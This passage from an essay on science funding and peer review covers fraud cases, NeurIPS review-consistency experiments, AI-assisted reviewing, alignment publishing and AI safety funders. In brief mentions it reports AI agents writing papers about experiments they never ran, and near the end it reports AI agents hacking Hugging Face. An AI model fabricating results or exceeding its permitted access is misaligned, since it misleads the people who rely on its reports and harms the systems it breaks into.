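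Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs, then owned by the equipment company Lucent, fraudulently claimed to have made transistors from organic materials and even from single molecules. In 2001 he published a paper every eight days on average, and many of his papers passed peer review at *Nature* and *Science*. In 2002 other physicists noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments contained identical random noise. An outside committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined, and Bell Labs fired him. *Science* retracted eight of his papers and *Nature* retracted seven.

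In the cold fusion and Schön cases, how quickly others could repeat the work mattered more than whether it had been reviewed. Cold fusion was announced at a press conference. Many chemists could buy palladium and heavy water and test the claim themselves, and it collapsed within months. Schön's claims passed journal review and lasted for years. His devices were very hard to make, and he kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his original data. Journal reviewers generally assume that the data are real, so they are poorly placed to catch someone who invents them.

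### How much can these cases prove?

The table sets the cases side by side.

| Case | Who chose the work | How long the money lasted | Review it faced | What it produced | What failed beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA's AI laboratories, 1960s | ARPA chose the laboratories, which chose the projects | Years, with few conditions | Light until about 1969 | The foundations of symbolic AI | Robotics fell short of the funder's hopes |
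| CIFAR's neural network programme | Hinton and the other members | Ten years under Hinton | Approval of the programme, then journals and conferences | Helped to keep neural networks alive | CIFAR's account doesn't say |
| Karikó's mRNA work | Karikó, with Weissman from the late 1990s | From one insecure job to the next | Grant panels refused it, and a journal published it | A basis for COVID-19 vaccines | CureVac's unmodified vaccine |
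| Bell Labs before 1984 | Managers set the problems and staff chose the methods | Decades | Mostly internal | The transistor and information theory | The Picturephone |
| Venture Research | Braben and two others | Three years, often renewed | One friendly expert and BP's board | 14 transformative discoveries, by Braben's count | At least one project that left little trace |
| Cold fusion | Fleischmann and Pons | About nine years after the announcement | The press first, then other laboratories | No accepted result | Utah's institute |
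| Schön at Bell Labs | Schön and his managers | About four years | Leading journals | Retracted papers | Other laboratories' attempts to repeat it |

The cases include nearly every combination of freedom and review, and both good and bad results. Someone could easily pick three that support any theory. The National Research Council warns in the same history of computing that the choice of case studies can greatly influence the conclusions, and cites the economist Richard Nelson on how hard it is to draw clear policy lessons from history.

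People also remember rejected proposals that later succeeded more than those that didn't. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 unorthodox proposals, ten of which would lead to breakthroughs, and can afford 100. A panel that chose at random would reject nine of the ten on average. A very good panel, five times as likely to fund a future breakthrough as any other proposal, would still reject about five. If those five researchers found money elsewhere, each would have a story like Karikó's, and the panel would seem to have judged badly. Nobody would write about the other 895 rejected proposals. A funder who backed rejected ideas in general because of these stories would find roughly one breakthrough in every 180.

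Stories of rejection therefore can't show whether a panel is bad, because good panels produce them too. To judge a panel, someone would have to follow up everything it rejected, including the proposals that came to nothing. The same problem applies to Bell Labs and CIFAR, which people study because they succeeded. Both also chose very able researchers to begin with. The comparison of Howard Hughes investigators with similar scientists is better evidence on the value of freedom, because it was designed to allow for differences in ability.

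But a single case can disprove a claim that something never happens. Panels sometimes reject extremely valuable work, and an idea that looks dead can recover after decades. If one funder controls a field, such a mistake can end a line of research, while a second funder with different tastes gives it another chance. This is a good reason to have several funders, but they need to decide independently. American officials changed course on robotics partly in response to a British report, so their decision was not an independent judgment of the field.

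The cases also support checking results in ways that don't depend on trusting the researcher. Investigators examined the failures of cold fusion and Schön in detail, so this lesson relies less on selective memory than the stories of neglected genius do. Such checks need not make funders more timid, because a funder can let a researcher try anything and still insist on seeing the data and pay another laboratory to repeat an important result. The Department of Energy panel's advice on cold fusion was likewise sensible, because small grants for careful experiments would have risked little money on an idea that would have revealed a great deal if it was right.

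The cases don't show that abolishing peer review produces more breakthroughs, that people rejected by panels are usually ahead of their time, or that patient funders will get good results. They also don't show how much money to move from ordinary grants to bold ones, because that depends on how many bold projects failed, and hardly anybody counted the failures.

Patient funding may also be less useful in AI safety than it was in these fields. Neural networks took more than 50 years to get from the perceptron to the 2012 contest, and mRNA took about 30 years to get from Karikó's first proposals to a vaccine. An alignment method would be little use if it arrived decades after the systems it was meant for. Success may also be harder to recognise. Hinton's group convinced sceptics by winning a public contest, and the mRNA vaccines went through large clinical trials. Alignment researchers don't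 yet have a test that shows as clearly that a method will keep working on systems much more capable than today's, so a funder could support the right researcher for ten years without knowing it.

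## Do journals and conferences hold back AI safety research?

Alignment researchers have no decisive test of their methods, so they depend heavily on how colleagues judge a finished paper. In machine learning, those colleagues are usually conference reviewers. Three large conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, fill the role of journals in most other sciences. Their reviewers read full papers, and an acceptance helps a researcher get jobs and grants.

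If Gross and Bergstrom are right, unorthodox researchers should fare better when reviewers judge their finished work than when reviewers judge their grant proposals. This advantage shrinks if reviewers judge results inconsistently or all undervalue the same kind of work.

### How a conference chooses its papers

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who ran paper selection for NeurIPS 2021, describe the process in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Authors submitted anonymous papers at the end of May. Almost every paper got at least three unpaid reviewers, who scored it from 1 to 10. Authors had a week to answer the reviews, the reviewers discussed the paper, and an area chair responsible for a batch of papers recommended a decision. More senior chairs then made the standards more consistent and discussed borderline cases. Authors heard the result at the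 end of September. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 of the 9,122 papers.

To find out how much decisions depended on the choice of reviewers, the organisers gave about a tenth of the papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran an earlier version of the experiment at the 2014 conference and analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
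| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but not by much. If the 2021 committees had accepted papers at random, at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35% of them. The 23% disagreement rate counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the rate was 27%.

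One rejection is weak evidence that a paper is bad. In the 2021 experiment, a typical paper had a 23% chance of acceptance by each committee. That chance fell to 15% if the other committee had rejected the paper and rose to 49% if that committee had accepted it, so an author learns more from an acceptance than from a rejection. Beygelzimer and colleagues also mention that more than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues.

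Many of the disputed papers were close calls. When the organisers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews, the area chairs answered 48% of the time that the paper could have gone either way. But in 24 cases both committees were unanimous and reached opposite decisions. They agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One committee picked 29 papers to highlight with a talk and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists.

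Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often the 2014 papers had been cited seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers they could trace, reviewers' scores had no detectable relationship with citations. This is partly because accepted papers had fairly similar scores, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Among rejected papers, higher scores did go with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

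### Bad luck or shared taste?

Random rejections mostly delay a paper, because the next committee may like it. A taste that nearly all reviewers share is a bigger obstacle, since resubmitting doesn't help. The NeurIPS experiments can't detect a shared taste. If both committees undervalue theoretical work, they will both reject it, and the experiment will count this as consistency. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that choose papers by counting references. The committees would agree perfectly, but their choices would be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that some variety among reviewers is useful because it can stop a conference from consistently rejecting one type of paper.

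The founders of the Alignment journal, a new publication for alignment research, write that machine-learning conferences over-emphasise short-term capabilities at the expense of long-term conceptual understanding. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, which researchers often measure with a score on a standard test. The complaint is plausible because a busy reviewer can quickly see whether a method beats its rivals on a test, but needs much longer to decide whether a new definition of deception is useful.

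The founders give no figures to support the claim. Silva's count of safety papers grew sharply between 2020 and 2025, so conferences are not closed to the subject. But the count doesn't show what share of safety submissions were rejected, and it could rise even if conferences accepted only those safety papers with good test scores and rejected all conceptual ones.

ICLR would be a good place to check, because it publishes reviews of rejected papers too. Someone could sort its safety submissions into conceptual and test-driven papers and compare their acceptance rates. The comparison would have to allow for differences in quality, and it would miss conceptual papers that nobody submitted because they expected a rejection. Until somebody does this, the complaint rests on researchers' experience. That is some evidence, but people whose papers were rejected for good reasons would probably make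 the same complaint.

### More papers and AI-written reviews

The system that Beygelzimer and colleagues tested was much smaller than today's. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). At three reviews per paper and two hours per review, reviewing the 2026 submissions would take experts about 184,000 hours. Venue size also limits how many papers conferences can accept, because most promise an in-person presentation slot for every accepted paper, as *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) points out. Some senior area chairs have publicly objected to rejecting papers just to fit the venue.

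The evidence up to 2025 doesn't show that acceptance decisions have become more random. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores from nine years of ICLR to separate each paper's quality from the noise in its reviews, then simulated two committees judging each paper. The committees disagreed about 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend while submissions grew 24-fold. These figures are probably a little low, since the method estimates 22% disagreement with four reviewers per paper, while NeurIPS measured 27%. Huang's data also end before the jump in submissions in 2026.

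Conferences have started to limit who can submit. For 2027, ICLR will allow an author who has never published at a major venue to submit only one paper without a qualified reviewer as a co-author. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, this rule blocked 3.6% of papers. New authors led 76% of the blocked papers but made up 29% of all authors. AI safety relies on newcomers, so the rule may affect it more than other fields. A mathematician entering the field with two papers and no qualified reviewer as a co-author could submit only one of them.

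Many reviewers now use AI. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that detection software classed 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated, but only 9% of the papers as more than half AI-generated. ICLR's organisers ran two detectors of their own and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged. They also rejected papers whose references did not exist, after at least three people had checked each one.

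*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to one of two policies on AI use. One policy banned AI, and the other let reviewers use it to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Acceptance rates were almost identical, at 27.0% and 26.5%. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI, compared with 91.5% of those allowed to use it. More than a third of the second group admitted to at least one use that their policy did not allow.

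That is reassuring about AI as an assistant, but less informative about reviews written entirely by AI, because both policies prohibited them. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers connected to 398 reviewers who had broken rules they had agreed to.

Another conference, AAAI, tried AI reviews openly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes this as the first full-scale live study of AI reviews at a major conference. Each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review with no score, for less than $1 a paper. According to the Alignment journal's summary, survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine aspects, especially for finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, which matters most when reviewing an unusual paper.

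### Could AI make conferences reward polish?

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that authors and reviewers could push each other towards worse research. In its model, an author either writes papers designed to please reviewers or explores something uncertain. A reviewer either checks the claims carefully or relies on superficial signs of quality. AI tools make it easier to produce papers designed to please reviewers. Reviewers then have more to read and are tempted to check less, which makes writing to please them even more rewarding.

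In their numerical example, an acceptance is worth 1 to the author. Producing a pleasing paper subtracts 0.1 and producing an exploratory one subtracts 0.2, whether or not the paper is accepted. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of pleasing ones, while superficial reviewers accept 45% of exploratory papers and 65% of pleasing ones. When every reviewer is careful, an exploratory paper earns 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 on average and a pleasing one earns 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, so authors explore. When a quarter of reviews are superficial, the acceptance rates are 60% and 50%, and both kinds of paper earn 0.40. If the superficial share is any higher, authors do better by writing pleasing papers, even if most reviewers are still careful.

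The field can get stuck in a state where everyone explores and checks carefully, or in one where nobody does. Conferences accept 65% of papers in both, so publication counts would not reveal a problem. In the example, accepted papers have 40% less scientific value in the second state, but this follows from Liu and colleagues' assumption that a pleasing paper has a value of 0.6 and an exploratory one a value of 1. When they set the value of a pleasing paper at 1.2 instead, the second state was better. Getting out of the second state is hard, because every author would have a reason to explore only if a conference guaranteed careful review for more than three-quarters of papers. Guaranteeing it for only half would not free a field that was firmly stuck.

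Parts of this have fairly good evidence. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of the papers. They also cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which people were more likely to choose the more novel proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, was not. Newer AI systems may do better. In the ICML survey, reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload, which fits the model.

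We lack evidence that authors are giving up exploratory work because of how reviewers behave. The ICML result also suggests that reviewers can use AI more widely without changing which papers are accepted. Liu and colleagues present the model as a warning about a mechanism, not as a forecast for any particular conference.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler model, in which reviewers can properly check a limited number of claims. If a conference can check 10,000 papers and receives 30,000, it checks a third and judges the rest on appearances. As that share falls, authors shift their effort from being right to looking right. But in this model, a conference that can check everything gives every paper exactly the score it deserves. Real conferences were much less accurate than that long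 before submissions surged. In 2014, the average scores of the two NeurIPS committees had a correlation of only 0.55.

You et al. want AI tools to check claims instead of imitating reviewers. This could help alignment researchers whose work consists of proofs or code, because a computer can check a proof or rerun an experiment. It would help less with proposals for better ways to think about an AI system's goals. If conferences came to trust only papers that a machine could check, conceptual work might become even harder to publish.

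### Publishing without a conference

AI safety researchers can share their work without waiting for a journal or conference to review it. They can post a preprint, a paper that hasn't yet been reviewed, on the online repository arXiv. They can also write for LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, whose members have to earn the trust of existing members. Readers often comment in detail within days. Adam Gleave, who founded the nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time of a conference, people have usually already seen the big papers on Twitter.

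Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". This delay is a good reason to share results before a conference but a weaker reason not to submit, because researchers can post a preprint and submit the paper on the same day.

The better reasons for not publishing are about effort. In *Publish or perish*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, David Krueger gives a "stylized" account of conversations with safety researchers outside universities. They said that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Krueger's account is one side's summary of an argument, so it can't show how common each reason is. Krueger also wondered,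 while admitting this was cynical, whether not publishing protects researchers from competition, since anyone interested in their work has to come and talk to them. Several readers thought this was unfair because anyone can read a forum post.

Krueger suggested that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can follow. One reader replied that thousands of academics already work on those terms, and asked what a dozen more would add. Another feared that, for some projects, preparing papers for conferences would cut real research by half or more, especially if it changed what people chose to study. The best reply was that most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, so researchers who weigh only their own costs and benefits will publish less than would be good for the field.

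Skipping conferences also has drawbacks for the researchers. Forum users read a few popular posts closely and may barely look at the rest. Outsiders may not read the work at all. One commenter had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, who had never heard of the authors and assumed they were unknown for a reason. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network arrives at its answers, is one of the most popular subjects in AI safety. Some researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" existing methods.

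A conference would catch some of these repeats, but not all. In some of the cases where two committees disagreed at NeurIPS in 2021, one had noticed closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

Conferences therefore have the most power over researchers who need the credit. A doctoral student who wants a university job can't easily ignore NeurIPS and may choose a thesis topic with its reviewers in mind, while a nonprofit's staff can ignore it for years if their donors don't object. Both can share their ideas without a conference's approval, but the student could hurt their chances of getting a job by spending two years on work that conferences reject.

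### A journal for alignment research

The Alignment journal's founders hope to offer proper review without the delays and narrow tastes they see elsewhere. They want to accept papers all year and bring in reviewers from neighbouring fields. They also plan to announce submitted papers publicly so that anyone can volunteer to review one, although editors will check that volunteers have the right expertise.

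The journal will publish each accepted paper with an abstract by one of the paper's reviewers, explaining its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. The founders tried this in 2025 with the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a conference on alignment theory. One reviewer wrote that a paper on random neural networks was "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but still useful. Readers would not have learned this from the paper's acceptance alone. Authors and reviewers rarely argued about the abstracts, though the founders had expected them to.

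The journal also plans to pay reviewers. Under one proposed formula, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page. This base pay doubles for an excellent review. Reviewers would also earn $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review delivered a week early would earn $600, and an excellent review delivered two weeks early, with the abstract, would earn $1,500.

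ODYSSEY used a simpler scale of $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract. Papers received an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so with the abstract, each paper cost about $850. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference. When the founders described the trial, they had not yet sent the payments or asked reviewers about them, so the trial provides little evidence on whether money improves reviews.

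The founders list several objections themselves. Reviewers may resent having an editor judge their work, and editors may be generous to friends. Outsiders may see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Many government employees and some foreign students can't accept payment, so the journal would let reviewers direct it to a charity, which is a weaker incentive. Paying by the page also suits conceptual work poorly, because a reviewer could spend days thinking through an eight-page argument and earn $260 for an ordinary review.

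The founders consider about $3,000 a paper reasonable, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. A small journal can afford that rate, but applying it to every paper submitted to NeurIPS in 2026 would cost about $92 million, so it isn't an obvious solution for the big conferences.

Authors and reviewers will be free to use AI. The journal is considering paying for specialised AI reports on submissions, but would probably show them to reviewers only after they had written their own. In late May 2026, the founders were still looking for founding editors and a part-time operations manager. Their published plans left open how selective the journal would be.

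The journal may struggle most to attract the people who need it. It is meant to be the final place of publication, so authors could not publish the same work at a conference. A well-known researcher would lose little by trying it, but a student with one good conceptual paper would have to give up the chance of a NeurIPS acceptance, which every hiring committee in machine learning recognises, for a journal that most of those committees have never heard of.

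## How do AI safety funders choose, and what have their choices produced?

Staff at a nonprofit can ignore conferences if their donors don't mind, so the donors do most of the filtering. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, which committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year, and it had committed $352 million in August alone. A good part of this money goes to things other than technical research. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its grants for technical safety at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025.

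Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the main funders as of November 2026. Manifund runs a funding platform itself, and many of the bulletin's figures for 2026 are targets or guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | No, but runs open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | No |
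| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | No |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | No |
| Four smaller funders, including Manifund | $7m | $33m | Yes |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because Manifund adds up two public lists of grants that cover slightly different work.

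Total funding for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, a little over half of it from Coefficient, although some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million, or 8% of the total. A researcher with an unusual idea and no contacts can send an unsolicited proposal only to these funders. Coefficient's open calls improve that researcher's chances, at least for work on the subjects Coefficient has chosen.

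### How many people have to agree?

At NIH, one critical reviewer can lower a risky proposal's average score, and panel members can dwell on its faults when they meet. Several AI safety funders avoid both problems by letting one or two people decide what to fund.

Regranting goes furthest in letting individuals decide alone. Manifund gives people called regrantors a budget to make grants without asking a committee. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). A strange project can get funded if one regrantor is enthusiastic about it, but that regrantor has to come across it first, and the budgets are small. In 2023, it took four regrantors to provide $143,000 for Timaeus, a new group that applied a branch of pure mathematics to how neural networks learn.

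At Coefficient, a typical grant needs one investigator and active approval from one other person, so an investigator who likes an unusual project only has to persuade one colleague, not a panel of 20. The harder part for an applicant is getting an investigator interested, because Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes how this can work. The grantmaker decides that an organisation ought to exist, writes a proposal for it and pitches it to possible founders. This can produce projects nobody else had thought to propose, but it is limited to the grantmaker's own ideas. EA Funds, which launched a small fund for early-stage projects in August 2026, takes applications from anyone because it expects many of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for.

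ARIA, the British public funder, hires scientists and engineers as programme directors for a few years. Each director designs a programme around their own view of a field and chooses projects that fit it. David Dalrymple designed ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme around the goal of giving AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety, which a cautious panel might well have called unrealistic. A researcher who thinks such guarantees are the wrong goal has little reason to apply. ARPA's AI laboratories in the 1960s had the same strength and weakness, because the people ARPA trusted had great freedom but shared an approach.

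The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is much closer to ordinary grant review. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding.

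About seven in eight applications failed at the first stage, while most of the full proposals succeeded. So feasibility counted when assessors knew least about each project. At the European Research Council, highly cited scientists with a very novel paper were also most disadvantaged in the first stage. The help with planning should counter this disadvantage, because it lets unusual applicants fix problems before the experts see their proposals.

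The Alignment Project brought in people from outside the field. Its winners include economists who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and physicists who want to make AI training more predictable. The three projects that UK AISI highlights are led by well-known researchers or come from an organisation founded by one, such as Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero. Publicity tends to feature famous names, so the other 57 projects may have less prominent leaders.

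The Long-Term Future Fund backed much smaller and more speculative projects. Between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. In its April 2019 round, it combined independent votes with a discussion aimed at consensus (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Most of its managers did other work in the field and judged grants part-time. The managers listed in *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) included two working safety researchers, Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger. Such people may recognise a good idea before it has a track record, but the search for consensus could still lead the fund to reject it.

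Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's risky grants faced legal rather than scientific objections. The fund was part of a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and grants to individuals, companies or projects close to politics carried more legal risk. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's outgoing head recalls starting to consider only what the charity could comfortably handle, a restriction that would not show up in a study of reviewers' scores.

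### Letting recommenders disagree

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly gives away Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, uses a method "designed to favor" projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that excite all of them, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. The aim is to avoid averaging the recommenders' opinions.

Each recommender first states how valuable an extra dollar would be to each applicant, which usually falls as the applicant gets more money. The funder decides how much to trust each recommender. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn and gives the next portion of money to whichever applicant that recommender thinks would use it best. The recommenders discuss the results and change their valuations, and the algorithm runs again. The funder makes the final decision.

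Suppose three recommenders can direct $1 million each, and a strange project needs $300,000. The first recommender ranks it above every other application, and the other two would give it nothing. The project gets the full $300,000 from the first recommender's share. If the three had averaged their scores, it would probably have lost to projects they all mildly liked. But if the funder trusts the first recommender less and cuts their share to $100,000, the project gets at most a third of what it needs.

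Applicants can also ask for a quick "Speculation Grant" from one of about 40 people, each with $400,000 to $500,000 to give away. The fund reports that more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. An applicant therefore needs support from one of these people to be fairly sure that the recommenders will even evaluate the application.

In its main 2026 round, the fund recommended $63 million across 115 grants. The round also showed how administrators can reintroduce caution. Manifund reports that the company running the process did not put forward some applications its evaluators had recommended, and that the company's chief executive acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from evaluators. The company has since asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on disputed grants. The panel can't veto grants, but it gives critics another opportunity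 to object. The fund also withdrew a recommendation for one researcher because of public statements it found objectionable.

### From a high bar for moonshots to $160 million

In early 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, according to *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). Applicants started with a 300-word summary, and the funder aimed to decide within about two months. It admitted that its list favoured subjects its evaluators knew.

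Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* warned applicants that three areas would face a high bar. One was "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", meaning completely new ways to get AI systems to do what we intend when they are far more capable than people. The RFP gives two reasons for the warning: earlier attempts had failed to make clear progress, and the funder "may lack the expertise" to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. Applicants needed a strong record in a difficult field where feedback is scarce. They also had to show that the main problems were solvable and that they could test at least some of their ideas in the real world.

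The warning was unusually candid, and the worry behind it was reasonable. Open Philanthropy had faced a similar problem in 2016, when it tried to judge the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's unorthodox theory. A funder that can't tell good moonshots from bad ones will mostly pay for bad ones. But the rules disadvantaged newcomers whose ideas had no track record and couldn't be tested quickly. The funder's best answer was a "planning grant" of three or six months, which would cost little if the idea turned out to be poor. It would let an applicant develop a proposal and occasionally run a small pilot.

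In July 2026, a new nonprofit called Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient. The grant was Coefficient's largest ever for AI safety and four times what Coefficient had planned to spend on the whole 2025 call. Resolution's chief, Geoffrey Irving, had been chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, whose alignment team ran the Alignment Project. Researchers from that team and from Timaeus are joining him, and Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

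Resolution wants reasons to trust an AI system before anyone trains it to be superintelligent. AI companies mostly test their models and fix the problems they find, which may not reveal how a model will behave in situations that nobody can test. Resolution plans to study how neural networks learn and to prove theorems about training methods. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a judge spot errors. A theorem might show that unsafe behaviour becomes rare with enough training if certain assumptions hold. The researchers don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, but they hope to bring real training close enough to the assumptions for the theorem to provide some reassurance.

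They say that all of these bets could fail, and they would count evidence of why alignment is hard as a useful result. They also plan to rely heavily on AI to do the research, which could speed up the work but gives the bets a common weakness. Suppose there are five bets, each with a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Now suppose none can work unless AI becomes a reliable researcher, which has a 50% chance, and each then has a 20% chance. Each bet still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 34%. Resolution counters that working together raises the odds, because a partial success in one area can fill a gap in another.

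The grant has a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to others. The remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The announced conditions don't mention research results, so Resolution could still receive the second part if it fails to prove a theorem. Schmidt Sciences, by contrast, checks progress before each further year's payment. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, so Resolution will still depend on one funder's opinion when the money runs out. Resolution says the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

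Coefficient had clearly become more willing to spend by 2026, partly because its staff had come to expect very powerful AI sooner, but it may not have become more willing to back unknown people. Irving helped develop the main method companies use to align their models, and his colleague Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured mathematics post to work on alignment. Both could have passed the 2025 test of a strong record in a difficult field. Coefficient took a big risk on the research but knew a lot about the researchers, as it did a few weeks later with Jacob Tsimerman's institute.

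Project Tailwind, a call that Coefficient launched in September 2026, is a better test. It invites founders of new safety organisations to apply for $200,000 to more than $200 million. If its early grants go mostly to people Coefficient already knows, the open invitation will have made little difference to unknown researchers.

### What became of the grants?

The most systematic public review of AI safety grants, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), covers only 23 of them. Sempere searched online for the results of these grants, which the Long-Term Future Fund had paid out in two early rounds at least two years earlier.

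| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. The share rises to 65% without the six grants that Sempere could find little about, which had received more than a third of the money. Some grantees with no visible results turned out to have unpublished work. Sempere left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Most of the individual verdicts were not published either, because Sempere feared hurting people who had taken reasonable risks.

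Sempere found the success rate a little disappointing but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. We can't tell from the number of successes, because one huge success could outweigh 22 failures. We would need to know how valuable the best grant was, which is hard to measure. In one of Sempere's published examples, the fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment. Their average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but nobody knows how many viewers became researchers.

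People who had already done similar work tended to do better. A funder could make safer grants by selecting for that experience, but it would then favour applicants who can afford to work unpaid until they have work to show.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the fund to donors, partly because it had high-quality applicants. That recommendation has expired, and the charity says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it can't apply its old evaluation to the fund's successor, which has a new team.

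The best-known success story is MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research. In 2019, Coefficient gave $250,000 to what became MATS, then a side project of some students connected with Stanford. The first group under the MATS name had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, gives this account in his annual letter, where he discloses that his wife works at MATS.

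The small grant looks like a bargain, but the 80% figure probably overstates its effect. MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and people able and keen enough to get in might have found safety jobs anyway. MATS could estimate its effect by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected.

Manifund gives a similar account of its $143,000 grant to Timaeus. Treating the grant like an investment in a start-up, Manifund estimates that its stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million when Timaeus joined Resolution, more than all of its regranting so far had cost. This gain is hypothetical, and it measures how much Coefficient was willing to spend on Resolution. If Resolution's research fails, the original grant will have been worth much less than $7.6 million. Still, regrantors spotted Timaeus three years before the biggest funder in the field included the group in its largest safety grant.

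Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped start, has a more direct claim to usefulness. In 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger says this expertise "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. His claim is plausible, though he is defending his own grants.

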